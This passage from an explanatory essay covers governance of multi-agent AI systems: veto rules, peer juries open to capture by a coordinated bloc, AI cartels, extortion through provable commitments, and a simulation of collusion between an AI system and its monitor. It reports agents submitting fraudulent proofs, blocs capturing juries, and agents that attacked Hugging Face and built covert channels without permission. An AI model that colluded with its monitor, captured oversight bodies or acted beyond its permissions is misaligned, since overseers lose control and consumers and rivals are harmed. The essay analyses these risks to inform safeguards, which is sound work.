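The researchers then removed the host. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the actor's own approved it, and a conviction needed the agreement of every organisation except the accused's. The same cheating now produced no crimes and no false convictions. However, these rules let every organisation veto the others' ordinary actions. The dishonest organisation never used its veto this way in the study, but a real one might use it to stop its rivals from acting at all.

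Agents can also judge each other. In Google DeepMind's first experiment with 100 agents, the whistleblowers had no means of removing fraudulent proofs. A later DeepMind paper, described in EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), studied tools for governing such a group. The tools made it possible to retract every fraudulent proof in the runs tested, but a coordinated bloc of about half the agents could capture the juries that decided on sanctions. Independent juries and designated "police" juries were more resistant to capture.

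The table suggests why a bloc of half is so dangerous. It shows how often the bloc controls the verdict, assuming that each jury is a random sample that decides by majority, the bloc always votes together, and everyone else votes honestly.

| Bloc's share of agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

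Larger juries protect well against a small bloc, but they help a bloc that already has a majority. Agents running on one model might also vote alike without planning to. A jury of police keeps the bloc out, as long as the bloc doesn't choose the police.

### Cartels can use the same tools

Commitments, reputation and sanctions all make agreements last, including agreements that harm other people. Two sellers competing for a single day would normally undercut each other down to their cost of 10, even if customers would pay up to 20. But if each submits a program that charges 20 when the other's program is identical and 10 otherwise, neither can profit by undercutting, because the rival's price would drop at the same moment. The high price is therefore an equilibrium even for one day. The sellers could also sign a contract that fines whoever cuts prices, or keep a record of who has been loyal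 to the cartel.

Duclaux and colleagues make this objection with a simulation in which mutual cooperation stands for collusion, for example between an AI system and the one supposed to monitor it. Eight programs played the prisoner's dilemma with incomplete information about each other, and the more successful ones spread. Among programs that needed to be 80% sure of a partner before cooperating, every population ended in defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the partner was, and in full cooperation when it removed 48%. A small leak of information could therefore greatly affect whether agents collude, at least among programs this simple. The model does not represent the people outside it, so the same result could equally describe beneficial cooperation, such as sharing a fishery.

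Extorters also benefit from being able to prove their commitments. A company like ScamCo could much more easily threaten a restaurant with rumours if the restaurant's agent could read ScamCo's code and see that it would carry out the threat automatically. A victim can use the same tools to prove that it will never pay, but only if it commits before the extorter does.

One reply is that designers can choose who sees what. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as adjustable for each setting. Agents that share a resource could see each other's commitments, while an AI system and its monitor would learn as little as possible about each other. A regulator could have access to both. This seems right but incomplete, because copies of a model already know a lot about each other without reading any code.

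Another reply is that a lasting record is a risk for a cartel, because a contract to fix prices is ideal evidence for a competition authority. Human cartels avoid writing things down for this reason. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, proposes a public regulator that raises penalties for agents that keep colluding. This helps against explicit agreements on a platform that the regulator can inspect, but sellers can match each other's public prices without any agreement.

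Withholding the tools would not reliably stop collusion either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face built their own message board, gave one another vetoes and in some cases signed their messages cryptographically, all without permission. Withholding the tools would also leave honest strangers who wanted to trade without contracts or records they could trust. The case for providing such tools is therefore strongest where the people affected by an agreement, or someone acting for them, can see and block it.
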